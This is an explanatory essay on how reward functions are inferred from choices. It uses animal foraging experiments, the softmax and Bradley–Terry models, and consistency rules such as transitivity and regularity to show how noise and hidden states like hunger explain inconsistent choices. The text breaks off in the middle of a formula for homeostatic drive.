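# Inferring rewards from inconsistent choices: lessons from adaptive explanations of animal behavior

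## How rewards are inferred from choices, and what counts as inconsistent

Reward inference means using a person's or animal's choices to estimate how much they value the available options. A reward function represents these values by assigning a number to each outcome, or to each action in a given situation. Economists, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists all use some version of this method because they can observe choices directly, but not values.

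In computer science, Stuart Russell first posed the problem of inferring rewards from behavior in 1998, partly because, according to an introduction on the forum LessWrong, humans and animals have no directly visible reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the behavior as given, usually as a sequence of actions, and searches for a reward function that the behavior would maximize. Ng and Russell wanted to infer rewards partly to teach machines skills by demonstration, and partly to discover what reward a "natural system" is optimizing. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list bee foraging and birdsong among the early motives, and cite the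 introduction of the 2000 paper.

The usual reason for estimating what choosers value, rather than just recording what they do and predicting more of the same, is that values carry over to situations nobody has observed yet. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom changed the rate. Past sales are therefore a poor guide to what would happen under a lower tax, but economists could estimate what buyers value and then compute what they would buy at other rates. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips. A route planner only needs estimated rewards that produce good routes, but learning what somebody actually wants requires the estimates to be correct.

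Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behavior was optimal, but recognized that too many reward functions fit this assumption. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes all behavior optimal, so it fits any data. They therefore used a heuristic to choose, among the reward functions that fit, the one that makes the observed behavior better than the alternatives by the largest margin.

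Optimality is only one possible link between rewards and choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this link the behavioral model, and every method of reward inference needs one. It describes how valuing a thing leads to choosing it, including the effects of the chooser's errors, beliefs and rules. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete behavioral model of human beings would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, so most algorithms use a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved impossibility theorems for learning rewards and the behavioral model together, so the model can't just be learned from the data.

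### The softmax formula

A perfectly optimal chooser never takes the worse option. Real choosers do so all the time, and the commonest way to allow for it is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann or noisily rational choice. Write v(A) for the value of option A, and call the set of options available at one choice the menu. On a menu of A, B and C, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = exp(β·v(A)) / [exp(β·v(A)) + exp(β·v(B)) + exp(β·v(C))]

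with one term in the denominator for every option on the menu. The number β, which is never negative, sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the chooser picks at random. If A is worth 1 more than B and nothing else is on offer, A gets 73% of choices at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Where choices form a sequence, v stands for the total reward the chooser can expect after taking an action, later steps included, and not only for what arrives at once.

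This formula has two explanations. One is that the chooser makes mistakes, but makes fewer of them when they would lose more reward. The other, which comes from econometrics and is set out by Rawat and Rust, is that the chooser always takes the option that is best at that moment, and the choices look random only because the observer misses part of what the chooser sees. If the missing part follows a Gumbel distribution, both explanations give the same probabilities, so a good fit to the formula is not evidence that the chooser makes mistakes.

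With two options the formula becomes easy to run backwards. Divide P(A) by P(B); the denominators cancel, and taking the logarithm leaves

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = β·[v(A) − v(B)]

The left side is the log of the odds, which we can compute by counting choices. Suppose a bird chooses feeding patch A 80 times and patch B 20 times. The odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. If we set β to 1, we estimate that A is worth 1.39 more to the bird than B. Statisticians call this two-option case the Bradley–Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same formula is used to rank tennis players from match results and to train the reward models that score a language model's answers, using people's judgments of which of two answers is better.

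The calculation recovers only the difference between the two patches' values, so values of 1.39 and 0 fit the bird's choices as well as 101.39 and 100. It also cannot separate the size of that difference from β, since a difference of 0.69 with β = 2 predicts the same 80 visits. The estimate depends on how often the bird visits the worse patch, because under softmax choice those visits are the only evidence of how much better the other patch is. If the bird had gone to A 99 times, the estimated difference would be 4.60; if it had gone all 100 times, the estimate would be infinite.

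### Three rules of consistency

The calculation makes sense only if the chooser values options on a single scale that stays the same from one menu to the next. Economists have worked out the rules that choices must follow if such a scale exists. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) defines the three that biologists test most often.

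Preferences are transitive when a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A bee that prefers clover to thistle and thistle to dandelion should therefore prefer clover to dandelion. Animals rarely choose the same thing every time, so researchers apply the rule to shares of choices. Bateson (2010), in *Rational Choice Behavior*, distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. The bee breaks the weak version if it chooses dandelion over clover more than half the time. It breaks the strong version if its preference for clover over dandelion is weaker than at least one of the other two preferences. Softmax choice always satisfies the strong version. If the bee chooses clover over thistle 70% of the time and thistle over dandelion 70% of the time, adding the log odds gives a softmax prediction of clover over dandelion about 84% of the time.

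The constant-ratio rule requires the ratio of choices between two options to stay the same when a third is added. A hummingbird that visits red flowers twice as often as blue ones should still do so after yellow flowers open. Softmax choice also satisfies this rule, because the terms for all other options cancel when P(A) is divided by P(B). The rule is a strong form of what economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, uses a weaker form, which requires only that the preferred option of the two stay preferred when a less attractive one is added.

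Regularity requires that adding an option never raise an existing option's share of choices. A starling that takes worms in 40% of its choices should not take them in more than 40% once beetles are also available.

A chooser who follows the constant-ratio rule also satisfies regularity, because a new option then shrinks all the existing shares in proportion. But a chooser can satisfy regularity and still break the constant-ratio rule, as a well-known puzzle about buses shows. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and rides a red bus the other half. Then a blue bus, identical except for its paint, starts running on the same route. She would presumably still drive half the time and split her bus rides evenly between the two buses. Her ratio of driving to red-bus rides would go from 1:1 to 2:1, which breaks the constant-ratio rule, even though no share has risen and nothing about her seems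 inconsistent.

Violations of regularity are harder to explain away. If the chooser always picks the option worth most at that moment, and adding a new option doesn't change the value of the existing ones, then the addition can reduce option A's share of choices but can't increase it. So if A's share rises, either at least one of those assumptions is wrong or the rise is due to sampling error.

### When the rules apply

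All three rules assume that the chooser and the options stay the same across the choices being compared. In an example from Schuck-Paim and colleagues, a diner prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences form a cycle, but nobody would call her irrational, because she was hungry for the first choice and full for the other two.

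An option can also change while keeping the same name. In another of their examples, a guest takes a mango from a basket that holds many mangoes and a single apple, but takes an apple when the basket holds equal numbers of both. In the first case, taking an apple would mean taking the last one, which is impolite, so it is a different option from taking one of several.

Experimenters can hold these things fairly steady with people, whom they can tell about the options. An animal has to learn about each option by trying it repeatedly, and if one menu feeds it better than another, its condition at the test will depend on which menu it had. Schuck-Paim and colleagues' own experiments with starlings are about this effect. Fawcett and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that the economists' axioms concern one-off choices, whereas an animal's choice in the laboratory is one of a long series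 that it makes over its lifetime, and the current options may be a clue to what will be offered next.

### Why biologists asked whether "irrational" choice could be adaptive

Behavioral ecologists came to these rules late. Their models of foraging treat an animal as if it maximized some currency that natural selection would favor, commonly the net rate of energy intake. Bateson notes that if an animal did assign each option an absolute value in such a currency, its choices would be transitive and regular as a result. But Sharoni Shafir offered honeybees pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and nectar volume, and found individual bees that preferred A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. When Bateson and her colleagues gave rufous hummingbirds a third flower that was plainly worse than one of the original two, the birds' preferences between those two shifted. Fawcett and colleagues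 cite similar findings even in slime molds, and ask why natural selection would produce such behavior. The mistakes may do little harm, or nervous systems may be unable to do better. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour*, raise two other possibilities. A rule that works well where it evolved may perform badly in the laboratory, or the researchers may have studied too simple a setting and been wrong about what is optimal, in which case the animal may not have made a mistake.

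Inconsistent choices have four candidate explanations for someone trying to infer the chooser's values. The inconsistency may be random error in choices based on stable values. It may come from a state of the chooser, such as hunger, that changes what the options are worth but is missing from the data. It may reflect beliefs about the environment, as when the options on offer affect what the chooser expects to find next or what its time is worth. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston argue that a forager that maximizes its rate of gain can violate both transitivity and independence from irrelevant alternatives. Finally, the inconsistency may come from the chooser's rule for valuing and choosing. For instance, a chooser that takes whatever ranks highest on the most attributes can favor different options when the set of options changes.

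### A running example

All four readings use the same invented data. A forager chooses among items that differ in how much food they give and how long they take. It makes 100 choices between A and B, and another 100 among A, B and D.

| Option | Food (units) | Time (seconds) | Choices without D | Choices with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 50 | 30 |
| D | 8.2 | 10 | not on the menu | 10 |

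D is a decoy, an added option that is inferior to at least one of the others. It takes as long as A but gives less food, so a forager that cares only about food and time has no reason to pick it when A is available. The comparison with B is less clear, because D gives more food but takes more than twice as long.

If we ignore sampling error, the choices break two of the three rules. The ratio of A to B goes from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates the constant-ratio rule. A's share rises from 50% to 60%, which violates regularity. B's fall from 50% to 30% doesn't violate regularity, since a new option may take choices from an old one. The data can't test transitivity, because A and B are the only pair the forager faced alone. A test would also need choices between A and D and between B and D.

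The log of the odds now gives two different estimates of the difference in value between A and B. With β set to 1, the estimate is zero when the menu excludes D and ln 2, or about 0.69, in favor of A when the menu includes D.

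## Modeling inconsistency as noise

The simplest explanation for the forager's choices is that A, B and D each have one fixed value, and the choices differ between the two menus by chance. Softmax choice turns this idea into a model. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, note that softmax is the only model of probabilistic choice that satisfies the constant-ratio rule, so a test of the rule is also a test of softmax. They think most researchers use it less because they believe it than because it is easy to fit and its parameters are easy to read as relative values. Softmax is also standard in studies of learning. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, describe models in which an animal or person updates each option's value after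 every reward and then chooses by softmax, with a "sensitivity" parameter that plays the same role as β.

Noise is a reasonable first model of inconsistency when a single individual chooses among options it already knows and its state changes little between choices. Even when these assumptions are doubtful, a noise model is worth fitting because its misfit shows how much remains to be explained.

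### One softmax for both menus

We can fit the running example by setting β to 1 and the value of B to 0, then finding the values of A and D that make the observed choices most probable. D is on only one menu, so the fit can match its 10% share exactly. A and B are on both menus, and under softmax the ratio of their probabilities must be the same on each. The best estimate of that ratio is the total number of choices of A divided by the total for B, which is 110/80. Its logarithm is 0.32, so the fit puts A 0.32 above B. It puts D 1.33 below B.

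| Option | Observed without D | Fitted without D | Observed with D | Fitted with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 58% | 60% | 52% |
| B | 50% | 42% | 30% | 38% |
| D | not on the menu | not on the menu | 10% | 10% |

When the decoy is added, A's observed share rises by 10 points, but its fitted share falls by 6. The fitted share falls because, under softmax, a new option always reduces the shares of all the others by the same proportion.

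With only 100 choices per menu, though, the misfit could be sampling error. The usual check is a z score, the observed difference divided by the standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance). If nothing has really changed, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time.

The 0.10 rise in A's share violates regularity only if it isn't due to chance. A got 55% of choices over both menus together, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 0.07, which gives a z of about 1.4. Chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about 8% of the time, so these data aren't reliable evidence that regularity is violated.

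To test the constant-ratio rule, we compare the log odds of A against B, which rose from 0 to 0.69. The standard error is √(1/50 + 1/50 + 1/60 + 1/30), or 0.30, so z is about 2.3. A change this large in either direction would happen by chance about 2% of the time, which is fairly good evidence against a single softmax. The ratio test gives a clearer result than the regularity test because it also uses the fall in B's share.

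The weak result for regularity is poor evidence that the forager obeys the rule. If A's true share rose from 50% to 60%, a test at the usual 5% threshold would detect the change only about 30% of the time with 100 choices per menu. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 385 choices per menu. Both tests also assume that the choices are independent. If a bird tends to repeat its last choice, 100 choices provide less information than the tests assume, and the correct z scores would be smaller.

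Detecting small effects takes far more data. Seshadri and Ugander recount that Duncan Luce, who introduced the constant-ratio rule, estimated that a convincing test of it would take thousands of choices. A rough calculation supports his estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the ratio from 1:1 to 1.1:1, an experimenter would need about 7,000 choices between A and B on each menu.

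Most ready-made tests for larger problems estimate the values with and without one of the options and check whether the estimates agree. According to Seshadri and Ugander, in simulations by other researchers these tests often rejected softmax when it had generated the data, even with very large samples, and often accepted it when another model had. They also show that the amount of data any test needs in the worst case grows at least exponentially with the number of options if the rule could fail on any possible menu. The minimum is much lower for a few small menus, so an experimenter with limited data does better to choose in advance one or two menus where a violation seems likely.

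### What a break in regularity would rule out

Testing regularity is worth the extra data because a violation rules out much more than softmax. In a random-utility model, the value of every option fluctuates from one choice to the next, and the chooser takes whichever option is worth most at that moment. Softmax is one such model, but the fluctuations can follow any distribution and can be correlated across options. For the commuter with the red and blue buses, the values of the two buses rise and fall together, so adding the blue bus makes the commuter take the red bus less often but drive just as often. A random-utility model can therefore violate the constant-ratio rule.

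Noise in the options' values can't break regularity, because whenever A is worth more than both B and D, it is also worth more than B alone. This holds for any distribution of values, as long as adding D doesn't change the distribution for A and B.

This limits how well a random-utility model can explain the running example. If A's true share is 50% without D, and D takes 10%, the most uneven split such a model allows is 50% for A and 40% for B, a ratio of 5 to 4 rather than the observed 2 to 1. The best-fitting random-utility model gives A 55% on both menus and has D take all its choices from B. That would be odd, because D takes as long as A and is more like A than like B, so we would expect it to compete mainly with A. But the data can't rule this out, for the same reason that they can't establish a violation of regularity.

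*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) notes that observed choice frequencies typically fall outside what random-utility models allow, so researchers need a formal test of whether sampling error could explain the gap. Choices can also pass the regularity test without fitting any random-utility model, as *The generalized stochastic preference choice model* (2018) shows with an example originally from Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter.

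Some human data violate regularity. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023) cites an experiment in which 42% of subjects did so. In the experiment reported in *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018), a formal test found violations in the medium-cost treatment and in the pooled data, but not in the other cost treatments.

Even a true violation of regularity would not show that the chooser's values are unstable, because the randomness could be in what it notices. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) combines a fixed ranking of the options with random attention, and can produce violations that no random-utility model can. In *Associative Networks in Decision Making*, Li, Tang and Zhang (2026) give one way this could happen, which is that noticing one option can bring another to mind. Suppose our forager prefers A to B but notices A only half the time, while it always notices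 B, so it takes A in 50% of choices. If it also notices D a fifth of the time, and D always reminds it of A, it will overlook A in only 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of choices, and A's share will rise to 60%. This simple version can't explain why the forager sometimes takes D, but it shows how a worthless option can increase a better option's share without changing the forager's preferences.

### One chooser or many

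The calculations so far assume that one forager made all 200 choices. But researchers often pool choices from many individuals, because few subjects will make hundreds of choices from the same menu. Si (2026) warns in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that a 60% share for A could then mean that everyone chooses A 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always choose A and the rest never do.

Pooling choices across individuals can break the constant-ratio rule even if every individual obeys it. Suppose half the foragers always take A. The other half always take B when only A and B are available, but when D is added they take D a fifth of the time and B otherwise. No forager's preference between A and B has changed, but the pooled shares go from 50% A and 50% B to 50% A, 40% B and 10% D, which changes the ratio of A to B.

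Transitivity can fail in the same way. Si uses data from a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Strong transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 84%. The violation could mean that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but the figures would also fit a population in which some people always want chocolate, others always want fruit, and most prefer KitKat to M&M's. Si developed a test that allows for such differences between people and applied it to this experiment and to one on judging the similarity of images. The differences were enough to explain the violations in both.

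Pooling can't explain every inconsistency. In another of Si's examples, the group prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and A to C only 60% of the time. No mixture of people who each choose according to a single scale of values could produce those figures. Pooling also can't create a break in regularity if the same mix of individuals faces both menus, because if adding D doesn't make any individual choose A more often, it can't raise the average. But if different animals face the two menus, a chance difference between the groups can look like a decoy effect.

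### Mistakes or unseen reasons

When softmax does fit the choices, we still have to decide whether the randomness comes from the chooser's mistakes or from information the observer doesn't have. Rawat and Rust trace the second interpretation to economics, where Daniel McFadden used it in the 1970s and Rust later extended it to sequences of choices.

To derive the formula from hidden information, suppose option i is worth v(i) + ε(i) at the moment of choice. The forager knows both parts, but the observer knows nothing about the preference shock ε(i) except its distribution. Let the shocks be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a longer right tail. The probability that a shock is below x is then exp(−e^(−x)).

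Suppose that A's shock turns out to be x. A then beats B if B's shock is below x + v(A) − v(B), which has probability

exp(−e^(−x) · e^(v(B) − v(A)))

The probability that A beats D has the same form. Multiplying the two together, and then by the density of A's own shock, which is e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)), gives

e^(−x) · exp(−S · e^(−x)), where S = 1 + e^(v(B) − v(A)) + e^(v(D) − v(A))

To get the overall probability of choosing A, we add this up over all possible values of x. Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the sum into the area under the curve exp(−S·t) from t = 0 upward, which is 1/S. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by e^(v(A)) gives

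P(A) = e^(v(A)) / [e^(v(A)) + e^(v(B)) + e^(v(D))]

This is softmax with β = 1. Smaller shocks correspond to a larger β, so on this reading a larger β means that the observer is missing less of what affects the choice, not that the chooser is more careful. The Gumbel distribution is mostly a convenient choice. Rawat and Rust note that normally distributed shocks would be just as natural, but they don't lead to a simple formula.

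The two readings lead to opposite advice for someone who wants to help the chooser. The bird from the previous section visited patch A 80 times and patch B 20 times. With β at 1 and B's value at 0, A is worth 1.39. If the visits to B are errors, the bird gets an average of 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11 per visit, and a keeper who closed patch B would raise this by 0.28, to 1.39. If the bird instead goes to B only when there is a hawk near A, or for some other reason the keeper can't see, it gets the better of the two patches each time. With Gumbel shocks that average zero, this is worth ln(e^1.39 + e^0) = ln 5, or 1.61 per visit, and closing patch B would lower it by 0.22, to 1.39.

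An inconsistent choice should be corrected if it is an error, but if it has unseen reasons, they should be respected, either by leaving the choice open or by finding out what they are. This also applies to people, including those who compare chatbot answers and have needs that nobody recorded.

Interpreting inconsistent choices as errors under softmax also means assuming that frequent mistakes are minor, because an even split between two options implies that they are nearly equal in value. Si objects that people may choose inconsistently between two health insurance plans because the plans are hard to compare, even if one is much better. They could then lose far more by choosing the worse plan than softmax implies.

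When choices form a sequence, the two readings can also lead to different inferred rewards, because they value future choices differently. A chooser with hidden information expects to use it again later, so a future menu of two equally good options is worth ln 2, or 0.69, more than either option alone (at β = 1). According to Rawat and Rust, the first inverse reinforcement learning method to use softmax, published by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007, treated the randomness as error and gave future menus no such bonus. Two researchers fitting the same choices could therefore disagree about how much the chooser values keeping its options open.

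In a third reading, the chooser has a direct preference for randomizing. Maximum-entropy methods, which are common in inverse reinforcement learning, assume this and arrive at the same softmax formula. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about randomness for its own sake. They mention a more plausible interpretation for one-off choices, in which learning about the options takes effort and the chooser learns only as much as is worthwhile.

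### Why a well-adapted animal might not always take the best option

Biologists call it partial preference when an animal sometimes takes the less profitable option. If the odds of reward are fixed and each try is independent, always taking the better option earns the most. But these conditions are more typical of a laboratory than of the wild. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that animals may be adapted to options that change over time, which they can only track by continuing to try them. There is evidence for this in very simple animals. *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study of C. elegans* reports that roundworms spent longer sampling patches of bacteria when the patches differed more from those they had recently fed on, and rarely sampled when there was no difference.

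A visit to the worse patch can therefore be worthwhile for the information it brings. This fits neither reading of softmax perfectly. The visit earns less food, as an error would, but if a keeper closed the patch, the bird couldn't find out whether the patch had improved.

Animals also have reason to spread their choices when food grows back. They often show matching, where an option's share of their choices equals its share of the rewards they collect. Guo and Hermundstad (2025), in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, modeled a forager that samples each option at a fixed rate, and found that matching is optimal in many environments where all the options replenish in the same way. It may not be optimal if they replenish differently, as when one refills on its own schedule and another starts over whenever it is disturbed. Under matching, a visit to any option is equally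 likely to be rewarded. If our bird is matching, its 80 visits to A and 20 to B show that A can support more visits, but fitting a softmax would wrongly imply that a visit to A is worth 1.39 more than a visit to B.

An animal may also be unsure what it is looking at. Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, treated foraging for camouflaged prey as a signal detection problem and predicted that a bird's probability of attacking should depend on how common the prey is. Great tits adjusted their attacks in the predicted direction, but slowly. Their behavior suited average conditions over several hours, reaching into the previous day, so an observer who compared it only with current conditions would see errors.

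Finally, animals may make fewer mistakes when mistakes do more harm. Schuck-Paim and colleagues credit this idea to earlier authors, and note that such a forager, though not optimal, may often be close to optimal and avoid its most harmful errors. Softmax also makes harmful mistakes less often, but only if its values measure how much the animal really loses by them. A few extra seeds may matter more to a hungry bird than to a full one, so if we measure value in seeds, β has to rise with hunger.

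### The noise level is not fixed

All these accounts suggest that β should vary with what the animal knows and what it stands to lose. The most detailed evidence comes from Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*. They trained rats to go right if a series of clicks, flashes or both was faster than 12.5 per second, and left if it was slower. The rats made some mistakes even on the easiest trials. Researchers usually attribute these mistakes, called lapses, to inattention or clumsiness.

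The rats lapsed on 21% of trials with clicks alone, 17% with flashes alone and only 6% with both, whereas lapses caused by clumsiness should be equally common in all conditions. To test whether the combination simply held the rats' attention better, the experimenters kept the clicks informative but made the flashes uninformative by fixing their rate close to the boundary. These trials were just as noticeable as the other trials with clicks and flashes, yet the rats lapsed more on them. A better fit came from a softmax whose β falls as uncertainty rises, so that rats explore more when they are less certain what each action is worth.

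Changing the rewards supported the same model. When the experimenters raised the water reward for going right from 24 to 36 microliters, lapses became rarer on fast trials and did not change on slow ones. Cutting it to 16 microliters in other rats made lapses on fast trials more common. If inattention caused the lapses, both kinds of trial should have been affected, though only three rats took part in each version. When a light showed the rats where the water was, they chose correctly about 99% of the time, whatever the size of the reward. A study of monkeys, *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses*, offers similar evidence. Rewards had the most influence on the next choice in the sessions with the most lapses, which is hard to explain by fatigue or boredom.

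If β changes and we hold it fixed, we will mistake the change for one in values. For example, if our bird goes from choosing A 80% of the time to 90% because it has become surer of the two patches, fixing β at 1 makes A's estimated advantage grow from 1.39 to 2.20, although the bird values the patches exactly as before. Letting β vary helps less with the running example. If we take the even split without D at face value, either A and B are equally valuable, in which case no β would produce a 2:1 ratio, or the forager was choosing completely at random until D appeared.

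A more general way to test whether inconsistency can be treated as noise is to see whether any model can predict it. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose rewards drifted over time. They then tested models on people whose data had not been used for fitting. The best standard learning model, which used softmax-style random choice, predicted 60.6% of choices correctly. A flexible neural network given the same history of choices and rewards predicted 68.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found that even networks with only one to four units often predict human and animal decisions better than the classical models do.

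When a network predicts choices better, part of the apparent noise was a response to the chooser's own past, although the improvement doesn't show what the chooser values. A network that predicts no better may just have had too little data, since the advantage Eckstein and colleagues found grew with dataset size.

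## Modeling inconsistency as a hidden state of the chooser

Choices that a noise model would treat as errors may be sensible responses to hunger, thirst or fatigue that the data leave out.

Suppose an animal picks A over B 90% of the time when it is hungry and 40% of the time when it is sated. With β at 1, the log odds imply that A's reward is 2.20 higher than B's when the animal is hungry and 0.41 lower when it is sated. An observer who sees equal numbers of choices from each state but doesn't know about the hunger sees A chosen 65% of the time and estimates a difference of 0.62. This estimate is wrong for both states, differs from their average of 0.90, and hides the sated animal's preference for B. A keeper who relied on it would always supply A, matching the animal's choices 65% of the time. Supplying A when the animal is hungry and B when it is sated would match them 75% of the time.

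### The starling experiment

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tried to separate a decoy's effect on starlings' hunger from any effect on how the birds compare options. The birds pecked colored keys, each of which delivered a fixed amount of food after a fixed delay. The next trial began 60 seconds later.

| Option | Food (units) | Delay (seconds) | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, gap included |
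|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, slow | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Small, quick | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The two main options gave the same amount of food per second of delay, a ratio that strongly predicts preference when other things are equal. Both decoys gave half as much. But the gap took up most of the time between meals, and when it is included, the slow decoy provided four times as much food per minute as the small one. Birds that trained with the slow decoy therefore ate more.

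In the first condition, ten birds chose between the two main options without decoys. They also received free food, which imitated what one decoy or the other would have added to their diet. They preferred the large, slow option more strongly when the free food was scarce (p < 0.008), so a difference in intake was enough to change their choices.

Twelve other birds trained with both main options and one decoy at a time. Six got no extra food, so their intake depended on which decoy they had. They tended to prefer the large, slow option more after training with the small decoy, when they had eaten less (p = 0.06). The experimenters gave the other six enough extra food to equalize intake, and the decoy made no detectable difference to their preference (p = 0.68).

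The birds without extra food also appeared to break the rules of consistency. They chose the small, quick option a larger share of the time in three-option choices from training with the slow decoy than in two-option choices from training with the small decoy. This looks like a violation of regularity (p = 0.049), and the ratio between the main options changed too (p = 0.039). The birds with equalized intake showed neither effect, and neither group showed them when the two-option and three-option choices came from the same training period. So the decoy seems to have mattered because of what the birds had eaten, rather than because it was available when they chose.

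The samples are small and the results borderline. One of the two violations of regularity that the hunger explanation predicted did not reach significance, and finding no effect in six birds is weak evidence that there is none. The experimenters also tested each group separately and did not test whether the effect was larger in one group than in the other. Two other findings strengthen the case for the hunger explanation. Preference for the large, slow option grew faster over a session with the small decoy than with the slow one (p = 0.006), as expected if hunger builds up, and this difference too was absent when intake was equal. The direction of the effect is also hard to reconcile with a rival explanation, in which an option becomes more attractive when it beats a decoy outright. If that were so, the slow decoy should increase preference for the large, slow option, but the birds' preference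 moved the other way.

### Rereading the jays and the hummingbirds

Schuck-Paim and colleagues then asked whether intake could explain two earlier reports of irrational choice. In one, gray jays took raisins from tubes, where reaching deeper presumably felt riskier. One group first made 25 choices between one raisin and three, and the other made 25 choices between two identical single raisins. Both groups then chose between one raisin at a depth of 0.3 meters and three raisins at 0.7 meters. The jays that had been offered only single raisins chose the riskier three more often, which the original study attributed to a cognitive bias. But these jays had hoarded only 25 raisins each, compared with about 62 for the others, so they may have had more to gain from a large reward.

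In the second report, the rufous hummingbirds changed their preference between two flowers when a worse third flower, the decoy, was added. The original flowers yielded 81.9 and 92.0 joules per second, and the decoy yielded 59.5. If the birds visited the decoy about 20% of the time, as in the study, and split their other visits evenly, their average intake would have fallen by roughly 6%. Their preference shifted toward the richer flower, as the starling results would predict, but it is unclear whether so small a drop could produce the shift.

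Both rereadings are proposals that the starling experiment did not test. Schuck-Paim and colleagues asked for further analysis of the hummingbird data, including the intervals between feeding bouts, and did not claim that state explains every inconsistency in animal choice. Later evidence suggests that it doesn't. In *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, Jarvis and colleagues (2026) found that free-ranging animals changed their choices in response to phantom decoys, which are options an animal can perceive but not obtain. Animals can't eat a phantom decoy, so it can't have changed their choices by making them less hungry. This doesn't settle whether state explains the choices of the jays or the hummingbirds, whose options were real food.

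### Why the same food matters more to a hungry animal

The proposed explanation for the starlings' behavior is that food brings diminishing returns. Suppose the benefit to an animal is the square root of its total reserves, and it can choose A to gain 10 units of food or B to gain 6, as in the running example. If it starts with 10 units, choosing A instead of B improves its condition by √20 − √16 = 0.47. If it starts with 100 units, the improvement is √110 − √106 = 0.19. The extra four units benefit the hungry animal about two and a half times as much. If animals make fewer mistakes when mistakes are more harmful, the hungry animal should choose A more reliably.

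*Worth the work?* reports that monkeys choosing between 0.2 and 0.25 milliliters of juice strongly preferred the larger amount early in a session, when they were thirsty, and took the smaller amount more often as they drank.

Diminishing returns can weaken a preference for more food but can't reverse it, because more is still slightly better. A reversal requires some disadvantage to A, such as time, and A takes six seconds longer than B. If each second subtracts 0.039 units of benefit in either state, the extra time subtracts 0.23, which is less than the hungry animal gains from A but more than the sated one gains. With β at 9.3, this animal would choose A about 90% of the time when hungry and 40% when sated. The values behind the reversal at the start of this section could therefore be stable, as long as we describe them as values of reserves and time rather than of A and B.

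Schuck-Paim and colleagues cite experiments in which hungrier animals were more inclined to take a smaller, quicker reward over a larger one. They point out that whether hunger shifts choices toward the smaller or the larger reward depends on details such as the time between trials and the risk of ending up with too little.

A state can also change β without changing what the options are worth. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose more consistently when hungry, while their preference scores stayed about the same. The starlings were also slower to start pecking when they had eaten more, so they may simply have paid less attention. A change in β can move choices closer to an even split or further from it, but it can't change which option is chosen more often, so it could explain a fall from 90% to 60% but not to 40%.

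### Adding state to the reward function

If we know the state, we can let each option's value depend on it. For a chooser in state s, the log odds become

ln[P(A | s)/P(B | s)] = β·[v(A, s) − v(B, s)]

The simplest approach is to estimate the values separately for each state, as we did for the hungry and sated animal. This takes more data and doesn't give us values for an animal that is only slightly hungry. With a formula for how state changes value, we can estimate the values for states in between. The formula usually uses the animal's state at the time of choice, although its state when it learned about an option can matter too.

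Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe a formula based on how the body regulates itself. Each need has a set point, such as an ideal level of stored energy or water. Drive measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive. With energy e and water w, and set points e* and w*, the drive is

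d = (|e* − e|^m + |w* − w|^m)^(1/n)

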